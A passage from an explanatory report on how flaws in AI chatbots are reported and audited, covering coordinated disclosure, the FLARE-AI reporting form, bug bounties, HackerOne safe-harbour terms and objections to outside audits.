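- **A coordination centre** would send each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay.

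The coordination centre matters because similar models often share flaws. A message that gets around one chatbot's safeguards may also work on others, but reporting it to one company doesn't protect the other companies' users. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that researchers often either email a developer and hear nothing more or expose the problem on social media, and that neither approach ensures the flaw is fixed.

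By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of the proposal, but the shared system was still at an early stage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting channels. Only three let people report anonymously, and the number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a single form with six required questions. The form can produce a report for many recipients at once.

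This form was still a demonstration when the team released it on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Users could download their report and send it to others themselves. A company that helped design the form has not necessarily agreed to accept reports made with it.

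Bounties have also spread unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. OpenAI disclosed enough about an AI bug bounty to earn the point for it, and Anthropic did not. Because the index scores only disclosure, this does not prove that Anthropic had no such programme.

Legal protection is important because good testing can look like abuse. To measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a researcher might ask it about fatal doses 500 times. This looks much like an attack, so the company may ban the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of such bans discourages safety research.

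In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms for protecting AI researchers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting them promise to exempt good-faith research from some restrictive terms of service, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. The terms cover only systems the adopting company owns or controls, so a person testing a shop's chatbot might also need permission from the company that made the underlying model.

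Adoption is voluntary. According to CyberScoop, participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check for it before starting. It is unclear how many of the largest AI developers have adopted the terms.

### Objections to outside audits

Outsiders cannot see a product's logs, so they can establish that a fault exists and how often it appears in their own tests, but not how many ordinary users encounter it. This problem arose in the dispute over the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, where OpenAI cited internal data that outsiders could not check. To combine both kinds of evidence, outsiders can supply a precise test, and the company can search its records for similar conversations and let an independent auditor check the count.

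Personalisation makes the lack of access more serious. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that tests on fresh accounts miss harms that develop as a system adapts to someone. Two people from the same group may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and one person's view may change over time. Users can provide some of the missing access by donating their own histories, as more than 1,000 ChatGPT users did for the study of its memory, but they give up privacy by doing so. The woman with high potassium, for example, would have to reveal her medical condition to explain why advice about salt was dangerous. Cha warns that the work and disclosure involved would fall most heavily on marginalised users.

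Another objection is that companies change their models so often that a fault may disappear before anyone can confirm it. A fault may also seem to disappear by chance. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 20% of its answers to a question, an employee who asks that question once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten tries reduce that chance to about 11%, and 20 tries to about 1%.

Testers can make a report more useful by recording the exact wording, the date, the number of attempts and the model version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the person used the website, an app or another company's product, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. A saved test can then become a routine check on later versions. If the fault appears in none of 100 new attempts, its true rate under the same conditions is probably below 3%. Companies should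 be careful about requiring faults to be consistently reproducible, since dangerous advice in one in five answers could still harm many people.

Users who audit a product without pay do work that benefits the company. The WeAudit students explored about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. In Park and colleagues' experiment, students without AI help made about 23 attempts for every success. A bounty that pays only for confirmed faults doesn't pay for the other 22, although attempts that find no fault are also useful evidence of where a product works.

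Companies could pay by the hour for planned audit sessions and add a bonus for new findings. One practitioner who reviewed WeAudit worried that people would then pretend to work, so someone would have to check their records. Companies that pay for audits would also still decide what to repair. Several practitioners said they would use other users' expressions of surprise to set priorities, and one compared this to predicting which problems would attract media attention. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest that users also organise independently of companies to have other ways to press for repairs.

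The strongest reason for keeping a flaw secret is that publishing it may help abusers. This risk is far greater for a method of extracting weapons instructions than for bad advice about salt, which is of little use to an attacker and which patients need to be warned about quickly. For sensitive flaws, the 2025 proposal would inform affected companies first and the public later. A fixed delay gives companies time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so before it is published. Attackers could still find the flaw themselves if it were kept secret indefinitely.

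Sharing a report with more companies also creates more opportunities for a leak, and a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on its servers, and the person who found the flaw decides who receives the report. The form asks at the start whether the case involves sexual images of children. If so, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be a crime.
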